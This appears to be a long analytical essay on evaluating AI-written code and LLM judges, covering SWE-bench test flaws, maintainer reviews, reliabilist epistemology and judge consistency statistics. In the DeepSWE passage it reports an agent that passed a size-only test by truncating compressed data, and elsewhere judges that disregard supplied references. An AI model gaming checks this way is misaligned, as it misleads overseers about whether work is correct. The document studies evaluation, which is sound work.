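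*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks patches that pass the human-written tests against the task description. An AI agent studies each patch and writes a test for any requirement the patch seems to violate. The test counts only if the developer's fix passes it and a second agent, judging from the description alone, agrees that the task requires the tested behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, this method refuted 61 of 805 passing patches.

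The table compares four checks of patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The first and last used the same patches.

| Check | Passing patches examined | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests from *UTBoost* | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| PatchDiff, all developer tests, in Wu and colleagues | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Yao and colleagues, a search tailored to each patch | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| Strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

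The lowest figure is low mostly because the extra tests covered few tasks, and the highest probably includes some patches whose only fault was not matching the developer's choices. The two in the middle come from quite different methods applied to different agents. It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that about 8% of passing patches are wrongly accepted, though a rate twice as high wouldn't be surprising.

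### What maintainers would accept

Project maintainers can also check patches that pass the tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged (accepted into the code) years before. They weren't told which patches came from AI systems.

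The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their decisions were far from a perfect standard. To allow for this, the researchers counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

That is much higher than 8%, but the two figures measure different things. Maintainers turned down some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and these are false acceptances by the tests. They turned down others because the code was too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The agents also couldn't revise their patches in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would. Passing the tests is weak evidence that a project would want the code,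 though code that a maintainer refuses may still give correct results.

The same maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on one issue (3.7%). OpenAI's figure was 59.4%, and most of the gap comes from several differences between the two reviews.

OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and the cases it counted make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Finding one case in 27 issues is also weak evidence that the rate is low. The 27 issues weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%.

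The two groups of reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while the maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected one in a particular case. Even a flawed test can be right to reject a patch. For example, a patch that leaves pyreverse's diagrams unchanged should fail the `get_annotation` test, despite that test's flaws. The maintainers were also strict, rejecting about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. They could therefore also reject a working but untidy patch that had failed the tests, and the test failure would then not count as a wrongful rejection.

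Their choice of projects doesn't explain the difference. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from these three projects, or 23%, the same share as in the whole benchmark.

### Tests written for one change

According to OpenAI, overly strict tests arise because developers write the tests in a pull request "to validate a specific change". The developer who added `get_annotation` to pylint already had the function, so importing it by name was the natural way to test it. This did no harm in pylint, because the test would only run on that developer's code and later versions of it.

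The lenient tests have a similar origin, as *SWE-ABS* points out. Developers wrote them to check a single solution, but SWE-bench uses them to sort thousands of patches by other authors into right and wrong. The seaborn developer's fix, for example, removes every row in which either x or y is missing. Someone who has just written that line can confirm that it works with one example, and has no particular reason to think about a program that treats the two columns separately.

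Tests written specifically for grading can also pass many faulty solutions. Yao and colleagues also audited DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests. They refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts there, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. This doesn't show that purpose-written tests are worse, because DeepSWE's longer tasks have more requirements to miss and the attempts came from different models. In one task, the tests checked that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another. An agent's code ensured this by cutting bytes off the end of the compressed data, which corrupted it. The tests still passed the code because they compared only the lengths.

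On AtCoder, a programming contest website, experts write hidden tests to judge every program that contestants submit. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had five AI agents write new test inputs for 106 AtCoder problems. They counted a program accepted by the official tests as faulty only if, on an input that the problem's rules allowed, it crashed or gave a different answer from the one that independently written solutions agreed on. At least 906 of 20,375 accepted programs (4.4%) were faulty. People wrote these programs, so the figure isn't an error rate for AI outputs. The official tests were still slightly better than any single agent's tests at catching programs already known to be faulty.

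Tests written specifically to evaluate AI outputs can avoid requiring a function name that the task never mentioned, but they will still accept some wrong outputs, because no author can list in advance every way of getting a task wrong.

The test author's word is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The developer who tested `get_annotation` knew the requirement, had no motive to mislead anyone, and wrote a test that a reader can understand in a minute. These are the usual reasons for trusting a test, yet this one still fails correct patches. Such an author can vouch only that the test passes when their own change works. A benchmark needs a test that passes when anyone's change works and fails otherwise, which the author never claimed to have written.

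Having more people review the tasks didn't solve the problem. Three engineers reviewed each task that OpenAI kept in 2024, but in 2026 a larger group found serious flaws in 82 of those tasks. The later group had the advantage of knowing from o3's failures where to look. Researchers found the lenient tests in a similar way, by running them against patches that the test writers hadn't imagined. Wu and colleagues write of human-written patches that human authorship "identifies provenance, while correctness requires behavioral evidence", and the point applies equally to tests.

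These tests are still useful. If about 8% of passing patches are wrong, a pass on SWE-bench Verified is correct more than nine times out of ten. But researchers got the 8% figure by examining passing patches, and they couldn't have worked it out from knowing who wrote the tests.

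## Whether that trust passes to a learned evaluator

Someone who distrusts learned evaluators can argue from the way tests earn trust:

1. A test deserves trust because somebody who knew the requirement wrote a check that other people can read.
2. Nobody wrote the rule by which a learned evaluator decides. Training fitted it to data, and nobody can read it.
3. Nothing else gives a verdict the same standing.
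4. So a learned evaluator's verdict doesn't deserve the trust that a test's verdict does.

The SWE-bench audits weaken the opening premise because they found readable tests, written by knowledgeable developers, that fail correct patches. The argument can still hold if authorship and readability provide at least some support for trust that a learned evaluator lacks and nothing else can replace.

### Authors, readers and explanations

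A person usually wrote an LLM judge's prompt and rubric, but nobody can read how the model applies them. This matters little for a criterion such as "The reply states the refund amount", but a lot for one about empathy.

Human graders also apply written rules in ways nobody can inspect. Mughal and Bilal set their categories and boundary rules before sorting studies by what each oracle's authority rested on. When they re-sorted 48 of the studies, they chose the same category for only 40. Seeing works this way too, since people can recognise a maple tree without being able to state the rule they used, and nobody faults them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the philosopher Jack Lyons's view that perception is "inferentially opaque", meaning that its results don't come from reasoning the person could inspect.

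Human graders can be asked for their reasons. LLM judges give reasons too, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) found that these can follow irrelevant cues. The researchers had judges compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. They kept the texts fixed and changed only the labels: none, the true sources, the sources swapped, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. Both verdicts and explanations shifted with the labels. The researchers also measured how much an explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same.

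The labels affected the judges' scores less when the judges first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries using only those notes. People can check the quotations against the source. A judge's general explanation of why it preferred a summary is much weaker evidence of what produced the verdict.

The most doubtful of the three premises is that nothing else makes a verdict equally trustworthy. The maker of a thermometer doesn't know the temperatures it will later measure, yet scientists made thermometers trustworthy by comparing and adjusting them. If a similar process can make a learned evaluator trustworthy, nobody has to read its rule in order to trust it.

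### What a verdict rests on

The argument also assumes that the label "learned evaluator" tells us what an evaluator's verdicts rest on. Mughal and Bilal distinguish three properties of an oracle that researchers often conflate. Its *source of authority* is what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. Its *form* is the shape it takes, such as an assertion or a relation between two runs. Its *mechanism* is how it computes the verdict, for example by running code or asking a model. The term "LLM as a judge" describes a mechanism but doesn't specify the source of authority.

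They distinguish seven sources. The table shows what someone could cite from each to defend the verdict that `false` is the right output for 1900. It also shows how many of the 83 studies rely mainly on each source, and how many of those use an LLM judge for at least part of the grading.

| Source of authority | What one could point to | Studies | With an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specification | The written calendar rule | 35 | 8 |
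| The current code or its tests | The function already returns `false` | 17 | 1 |
| The model's own knowledge | The model's answer | 17 | 9 |
| Criteria a person supplies for the occasion | A reviewer's decision | 7 | 3 |
| A separate implementation | Another program returns `false` | 5 | 0 |
| An earlier version | The last release returned `false` | 2 | 1 |
| General signs of failure, such as a crash | Nothing, since either answer avoids a crash | 0 | 0 |

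Some of the 22 studies in the last column also use other mechanisms. In 16 of the 83 studies, the model's main role is to judge. In 65 it writes an oracle that something else runs or checks, and in the other two it validates an oracle from another source.

An LLM judge can apply a written specification, while an ordinary test can rest only on a model's memory. Of the 17 studies that rely mainly on the model's own knowledge, six run assertions. If a model writes `assert isLeapYear(1900) == false` from memory, someone who doesn't know the calendar rule can defend the line only by citing the model. The argument against trusting learned evaluators would then apply to this test too.

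Mughal and Bilal call their ranking of the sources "a conceptual claim, not an empirical result", and their counts show only where researchers look for authority. The most important boundary, around the model's own knowledge, is also hard to draw. When Mughal and Bilal rechecked 29 studies they had added later, they changed the main source in four and moved two of those into that category.

### One judge with three prompts

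Suppose an online shop's AI agent approves a refund for a jacket the customer returned after 35 days, and an LLM judge has to decide whether that was right. The shop could include its returns policy, which allows 30 days, in the judge's prompt. It could instead include a criterion the support manager wrote just for this evaluation, such as "Accept late returns if the delay wasn't the customer's fault". Or it could ask only whether the agent acted correctly.

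The policy is a specification because it is a lasting description of how the agent should behave, and anyone can inspect it. Mughal and Bilal would classify the manager's criterion as human-elicited because a person supplied it for this evaluation alone. An instruction to decide whether the agent acted correctly is neither, because it doesn't describe correct behaviour. A judge given only that instruction has to rely on whatever it learned in training about how shops handle returns.

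If the judge fails the agent and somebody disputes the verdict, the shop can open the policy and count the days, or ask the manager what counts as the customer's fault. Without a policy or a manager to consult, the shop can only repeat the model's verdict.

But putting the policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate by the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one. For example, if the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows its instructions should pass candidate answers that name Joyce John II and fail those that name Buffon.

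On a set of science questions, random swaps of this kind cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that failed every candidate would have scored 50%. GPT-5's accuracy dropped only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers used a wrong reference that matched the judge's own answer. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but many stopped doing so when the reference conflicted with what they had learned.

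GPT-5's result suggests that newer models have largely overcome this, but *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may make more biased judges. GPT-5.2's performance fell the most in the paper's tests of conflicts between a model's knowledge and the text it was given. Those tests used a different task, though, so the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence.

A judge that ignores its reference can still reach the right verdict. The flipt test in SWE-bench Pro expects a wrong value, and a judge that overrode it would pass correct patches. But nobody could then cite the test to defend the verdict. The shop can find out which source its judge relies on by changing the 30 days in the prompt to 40. If the judge still fails a refund after 35 days, it isn't applying the policy in the prompt.

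### The argument that model judges are circular

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, make a stronger case against model judges. They argue that in most current agent systems, having one language model validate another is circular, and that better models can't fix this. They begin with *warrant*, the support that a proposition has:

$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$$

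Here $P$ is the proposition, $O$ is the set of observations that ground it, and $I$ is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to $P$. Under their Definition 2, a step adds warrant only if it introduces new observations or new validated inference rules. A validated rule is one with an external guarantee of correctness, such as a mathematical derivation.

They then make three assumptions about the system:

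- It treats the outputs of the agent and of its tools as propositions of the same type.
- It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, whether the tool queried a database or a language model.
- It gives each proposition a status, such as fit to assert, and propositions from a language model can influence that status.

In the shop, the agent, which is a language model, produces the proposition that the customer qualifies for a refund. It then calls a compliance tool, which sends the proposition to a second language model. That model returns the proposition that the refund complies with the rules. The system records this as an observation because it came from a tool. Observations affect status, so the original proposition now counts as validated, even though nobody has checked the purchase date or applied a validated rule and its only support is another proposition generated by a language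 model.

Romanchuk and Bondar call this "self-licensing". They conclude that LLM judging is structurally unsound when the system doesn't distinguish the judge's propositions from observations. Using a more capable model as the judge would improve the arguments but wouldn't add any observations.

Such systems have a real fault, because an auditor who reads "compliance tool: approved" in a log can't tell whether the tool looked up the purchase or just produced a plausible sentence. The proposed remedy is to label tools by what they do. A database query observes the world, a sorting program computes from observations, and a language model generates propositions, which the system shouldn't store as observations.

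It is less clear that the reasoning is circular just because both models produce propositions of the same type. Two historians do too, and one can still usefully check the other's dates. A second opinion is evidence if it would probably have been different had the first one been wrong. Whether a second model meets that condition depends on how accurate it is and how often it makes the same mistakes as the first, both of which people can measure.

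### Whether a labelled sample breaks the circle

Suppose the shop randomly samples 500 of the agent's past refund decisions. Experienced employees check each one against the purchase records, and the shop compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. Say that 96% of the decisions the judge passed were right.

These labels record facts about purchases that weren't in $O$, so they seem to satisfy part (a) of Definition 2. The step from the sample to new decisions uses the mathematics of random sampling, a validated rule of the kind part (b) requires. Romanchuk and Bondar also say that one warrant is stronger than another if it rests on a superset of the observations. By their definitions, then, the sample strengthens the warrant for what the judge passes.

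They nevertheless write that "evaluator calibration" can't eliminate the problem. They accept database queries as observations, even though they hold that all access to the world goes through some cognitive, instrumental or formal process. If they objected that the employees' labels are also propositions because the employees interpret what they see, the same objection would rule out the database queries.

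A better objection is that the sample doesn't include the new refund. The shop has learned how often the judge is right, but not when this customer bought the jacket. The sample therefore supports only the conclusion that the new decision is probably right, and only if it resembles the decisions in the sample. This objection limits the shop's justification for trusting the decision but doesn't show that the justification is circular.

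To use the sample properly, the shop has to treat a pass as evidence with a known error rate instead of recording it as an observation. That drops one of the theorem's three assumptions, so the theorem no longer applies. Romanchuk and Bondar claim only that circularity is unavoidable in systems that meet all three.

The source of the labels is crucial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Jonathan Vogel in which a driver, Roxanne, believes her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and the gauge was right again. After many readings, she decides the gauge is reliable. Some philosophers say her mistake is running a "no lose" investigation, which could never have counted against the gauge. A team that checks a judge against labels from the same model is close to Roxanne's position, whereas employees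 with the purchase records can find the judge wrong.

Mughal and Bilal used a sample like this in their own review. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, screened the titles and abstracts of 2,245 papers and kept 178. Two people who couldn't see its decisions then screened those 178 and a random 207 of the 2,067 it had excluded. They would have kept 115 of these papers, and the model had kept all but one of them. The review reports this as 99.1% recall, which counts only the one miss found in the sample. If the model wrongly excluded papers at the same rate among those nobody checked, it missed about nine more, and its recall was closer to 92%. The sample gave the reviewers a reason to trust the model and an estimate of what it had missed, even though nobody could read its screening rule.

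### Trusting a process that nobody can read

The idea that a good record can justify trust, even when no one can explain the record, has a long history in philosophy. In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This view, called *process reliabilism*, explains why people are usually justified in believing what they see and remember without knowing how vision or memory works, but not in believing what they guess or wish.

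Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result *computational reliabilism*. They use Paul Humphreys's notion of *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to a person who doesn't know every element that bears on whether its result is justified. No human could follow every step of a large simulation, so if justification required that, nobody would be justified in believing the results of an epidemic simulation. They conclude that the justification has to come from outside the computation.

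They borrow an example from Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck. To show that a simulation is like the reliable machine, they look to four kinds of evidence:

- *Verification and validation*: the program correctly implements its mathematical model, and its results match measurements.
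- *Robustness*: differently built simulations agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, though they differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect.
- *History*: the techniques have worked before.
- *Expert knowledge*: people who understand the subject chose the assumptions and find the results plausible.

Users of an LLM judge can gather some of this evidence by validating the judge on a labelled sample, checking whether other judges agree with it, and looking at how similar judges have performed. Verification is harder. Somebody can check whether an epidemic simulation solves the equations it is supposed to solve because scientists wrote those equations down, but nobody has written equations for a helpful answer or a justified refund. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert knowledge,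 so an LLM judge lacks part of the strongest evidence that a simulation can have.

Ordinary reliabilists don't require people to show that a process is reliable, but in computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek ask researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability. Those reasons need support too, and Durán and Formanek say they can't answer where the chain ends. In the shop's case, trust in the judge depends on the labels, which depend on the employees and the purchase records. Tests have the same problem, since the historian's assertion about 1900 depends on sources that somebody else had to check.

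Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the approach to machine learning but denies that a good track record is enough. His main example is a 2016 classifier that learned to separate photographs of criminals from those of other people. It was right about 95% of the time on over 1,850 identity photographs. Its makers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the pictures. Durán still thinks that the classifier's output wouldn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the classifier has no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about them.

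One could reply that the record was too narrow, and that the classifier would have failed on photographs from elsewhere. Durán himself doubts it would have stayed as accurate on a larger, more varied set. He also thinks an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. Likewise, a judge that grades refund decisions well for one shop might do badly for another with different customers and rules.

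### Objections to relying on a record

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism, the view Goldman proposed, by imagining Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, but it seems irrational to many philosophers. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) surveys this and other objections, and is cautiously optimistic about views that combine reliability with evidence. The users of an accurate judge that nobody has checked are in Norman's position, and they would be wrong to rely on it even if it never made a mistake. Checking the judge against a good labelled sample would give them the evidence of reliability that Norman lacks.

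*Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (Adler, 2005) describes a case in which the evidence is available but still seems inadequate. A factory is known to produce exactly one defective widget in every thousand. Two inspectors, Smith and Jones, each get a detector. Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones uses her detector carefully and makes about three mistakes in 1,000. Smith offers to bet on the widgets they disagree about, and he would usually win, because with Adler's figures about three of every four widgets that Jones calls defective are fine.

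Smith has the better record, but we can't learn anything about a particular widget from his stamp, because he would have stamped it whatever its condition. Adler concludes that a high proportion of true beliefs can't be what justifies a belief. For graders, most of this problem can be solved by measuring how often they accept bad work separately from how often they reject good work. Smith accepts every defective widget, while Jones accepts about three in 1,000 of them. Similarly, if 95% of an agent's refund decisions are right, a judge that passes everything will be right 95% of the time and never catch a mistake.

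Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* raises a different difficulty, which is that it isn't obvious which process the reliability figure should describe. The shop's judge can be described as a language model grading text, as this model with this prompt, or as this model with this prompt grading refunds for damaged shoes, and the error rate could be different for each. Goldman answered with the example of somebody watching a friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. The spectator can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. That is reasonable for the next shot from the same spot, but it doesn't help predict how she will do from the halfway line.

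Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, also objects that an artefact's internal features are essential to its reliability, and that opacity about errors is a further problem. The leap-year function supports the first point, because 400 tests can prove it correct for every year, but only to someone who has read its code. No sample of a judge's verdicts can prove that the judge is correct in every case.

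Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* replies that transparency leads to its own regress. Thompson's rigged compiler illustrates such a regress, since people who read source code still have to trust the compiler. Reading therefore isn't a complete foundation for trust, though it can still help.

### An unreadable judge and an anonymous test

Suppose a learned evaluator has graded 1,000 refund decisions, and employees checked every verdict and found no mistakes, but nobody can say what rule it follows. Suppose also that somebody finds the test `assert isLeapYear(1900) == false` in an old file, with no known author, and that it has never been run.

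Under the argument from authorship, the judge's record is no reason to trust it, and the only reason to trust the test is that people can read it. If reliability depended only on a grader's track record, the judge would deserve a lot of trust and the test none.

Anyone who knows the calendar rule can easily accept the test. Reliabilists can agree, because the reader's belief comes from two reliable sources, reading and knowledge of the calendar. But few tests are this simple, and even a readable one can be faulty, like the pylint test that imports `get_annotation`. An anonymous test of 2,000 lines would also need a track record from running it on programs already known to be right or wrong.

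How far the judge can be trusted depends on which decisions it graded. If the 1,000 were a random sample, users can be 95% confident that the judge makes mistakes on fewer than about 0.3% of such decisions. But if only 20 of the 1,000 refund decisions were wrong and the judge caught them all, users can be equally confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of wrong decisions. If none was wrong, a judge that passed everything would have the same perfect record.

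Even a good record won't settle a dispute about one verdict. Someone defending the test can point to the calendar rule, but a shop defending the judge can say only that such verdicts are usually right, and will have to look at the purchase and the policy itself. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes behavioural tests for individual recommendations where nobody can look up the right answer. The tests distinguish a recommendation that has no support in the situation at hand from one that has support only under some more detailed versions of it, throughout it, or beyond it. The shop could likewise vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name or the colour of the jacket. A verdict that changes deserves little weight, but one that stays the same may still be wrong, which is why the paper keeps warrant separate from correctness.

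The two graders also differ when the requirement changes. If the shop extends its returns period to 45 days, a programmer can change one number in a test and see that the test enforces the new limit. The shop can update the policy in the judge's prompt just as quickly, but all 1,000 checked verdicts were made under the old policy, so the shop will need new labels to find out whether the judge applies the new limit.

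## Reliability: whether the same output gets the same verdict

A judge's record on past refund decisions is useful only if the judge would give the same verdicts again. If it passes a decision on Monday and fails the same one on Tuesday, its score depends partly on when someone ran it.

Researchers use the word "reliability" for several properties, and one can be high while another is low. *Repeatability* is how often one judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again. *Agreement between judges* compares different judges' verdicts, and *agreement with humans* compares a judge's verdicts with people's. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured the first two on 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. It used Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude 4.6 Opus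 scored 0.998 for agreement with itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. Agreement between the three models was only 0.76 to 0.82. Repeated runs of Claude would have shown almost no variation, without revealing that another model might mark the same essay differently.

### Allowing for chance

Two graders who pass most outputs will often agree even if neither looks at them. Suppose a human and a judge each pass 80 of 100 outputs and agree on 80 of them:

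| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Human fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If both handed out passes at random at these rates, they would both pass an output 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

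$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 80% agreement in the table overstates how well the judge does, because the judge catches only 10 of the 20 outputs that the human fails. A judge that passed everything would also agree with the human on 80 outputs, but its kappa would be 0. If both graders passed half the outputs instead, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

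### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Reliability without Validity*, collecting about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chat answers, with human preferences; JudgeBench supplied 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs with a designated better response. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 0.

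On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human preference in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and raw agreement of 84.9%.

Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute this gap, explains only a small part of it. An MT-Bench verdict can be A, B or a tie. If these are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the paper reports 0.48. Most of the difference probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. With the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 implies agreement of about 65% over all comparisons, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included. The judges seem good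 at picking the answer people prefer and much worse at recognising when people have no preference.

RewardBench has no ties, so chance agreement is about one half. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 95.6% implies a kappa of about 0.91, and the reported value is 0.898. On this benchmark, correcting for chance explains most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa.

The judges' ranking also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, the largest move in the study (14 places in the paper's summary, 15 in its full results). Many smaller moves mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, but Llama's fall is too large to dismiss. Its raw agreement dropped from 84% to 66%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 85% to 96%. MT-Bench measures whether a judge picks the answer people liked, and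 JudgeBench measures whether it picks the correct one, so a team that needs to judge correctness could easily choose a bad judge by relying on MT-Bench.

### Consistent verdicts from a biased judge

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items. Two of the most repeatable judges often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places:

| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
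|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% |

A judge can give the same verdict on every repeat and still be biased by the order of the answers, because an ordinary repeat keeps that order fixed. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent on repeats, but would reverse every verdict if the answers were swapped. Qwen 3 8B reverses its verdict after a swap on a minority of comparisons. In repeated runs with the order fixed, more than 99% of its individual verdicts matched its own majority verdict, so repetition alone would not have revealed the problem. Researchers detect it by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

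Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict on repeat runs slightly less often than the other two, but it was far less sensitive to order and had the highest kappa of all 21 judges on JudgeBench. But the researchers switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not hold for judges that reason before answering.

### How often a judge changes its mind

An average repeatability figure can hide large differences between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The *flip rate* for a question is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Both judges almost always gave the same verdict on many questions, but 28% of questions had flip rates above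 20%.

These figures probably overstate how much the judges would vary in ordinary use. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers, which are hard to rank, and left the temperature at its default of 1. The order of the answers also varied at random, so some flips reflect a preference for one position instead of random variation. With the temperature at 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

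Taking a majority vote over several runs helps, but mostly on questions where the verdict is already stable. A single verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs about 87% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 votes on average, and the 15 least stable questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%. Even with 50 votes each, the two judges chose the same winner on only 22 of the 29 questions, a kappa of 0.51.

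Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four larger models as judges at temperature 0, ten times each on fixed sets of answers. This study's flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree, which is higher than the share of verdicts that differ from the rest. If 10% of a judge's verdicts on a question differ from the rest, two picked at random will disagree about 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). On two benchmarks of pairwise comparisons, the flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

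Gemini 2.5 Pro's disagreement rate on one of these benchmarks, Arena-Hard, was 4.9%. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons, and on the remaining 12.5% two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The variation largely averaged out over 500 prompts, so the models it ranked first, in the top three and in the top five were the same in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

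Switching judges changed the results more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge.

A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0, which should in theory make it deterministic. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A shared server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change that order. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its answer may then change too. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) treats this mechanism as well established, and found that replaying identical requests to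 one dated version of a model on a single afternoon didn't reliably reproduce the results. Ayyagari regards the mechanism as the likely cause but didn't test it.

Repeatability therefore depends partly on the service that runs the model. Haiku 4.5 was by far the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's study, but slightly less steady than average in the study by Norman and colleagues. They turned off caching, in which a server returns a stored answer to a repeated request. Ayyagari didn't, and acknowledges that partial caching would make judges look more stable than they are.

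### Small changes in wording

Running an identical prompt again doesn't show what happens if somebody corrects a typo in it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven models four versions of each grading prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some synonyms. To separate the effect of the wording from the quality of the outputs, they used a statistical model from exam design:

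$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of an output, $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring at least $k$ under wording $p$, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply scores under that wording respond to quality. Each output has the same $\theta$ under all four wordings, so any systematic change in scores between wordings shows up in the wording parameters, $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_{pk}$.

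Choi and colleagues then calculated two figures for each judge and criterion. *Prompt consistency* measures how much the range of quality behind each score varies between wordings, and they accepted up to 10%. *Marginal reliability* is the share of variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they required at least 0.7. No judge met both standards on all 20 criteria, and GPT-4o met them on six.

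Separating the two figures matters most for judging images. Marginal reliability there was 0.80 to 0.96, which would normally suggest a dependable judge, but variation between prompt wordings ran from 16% to 132%. Scores from two slightly different prompts may therefore not be comparable.

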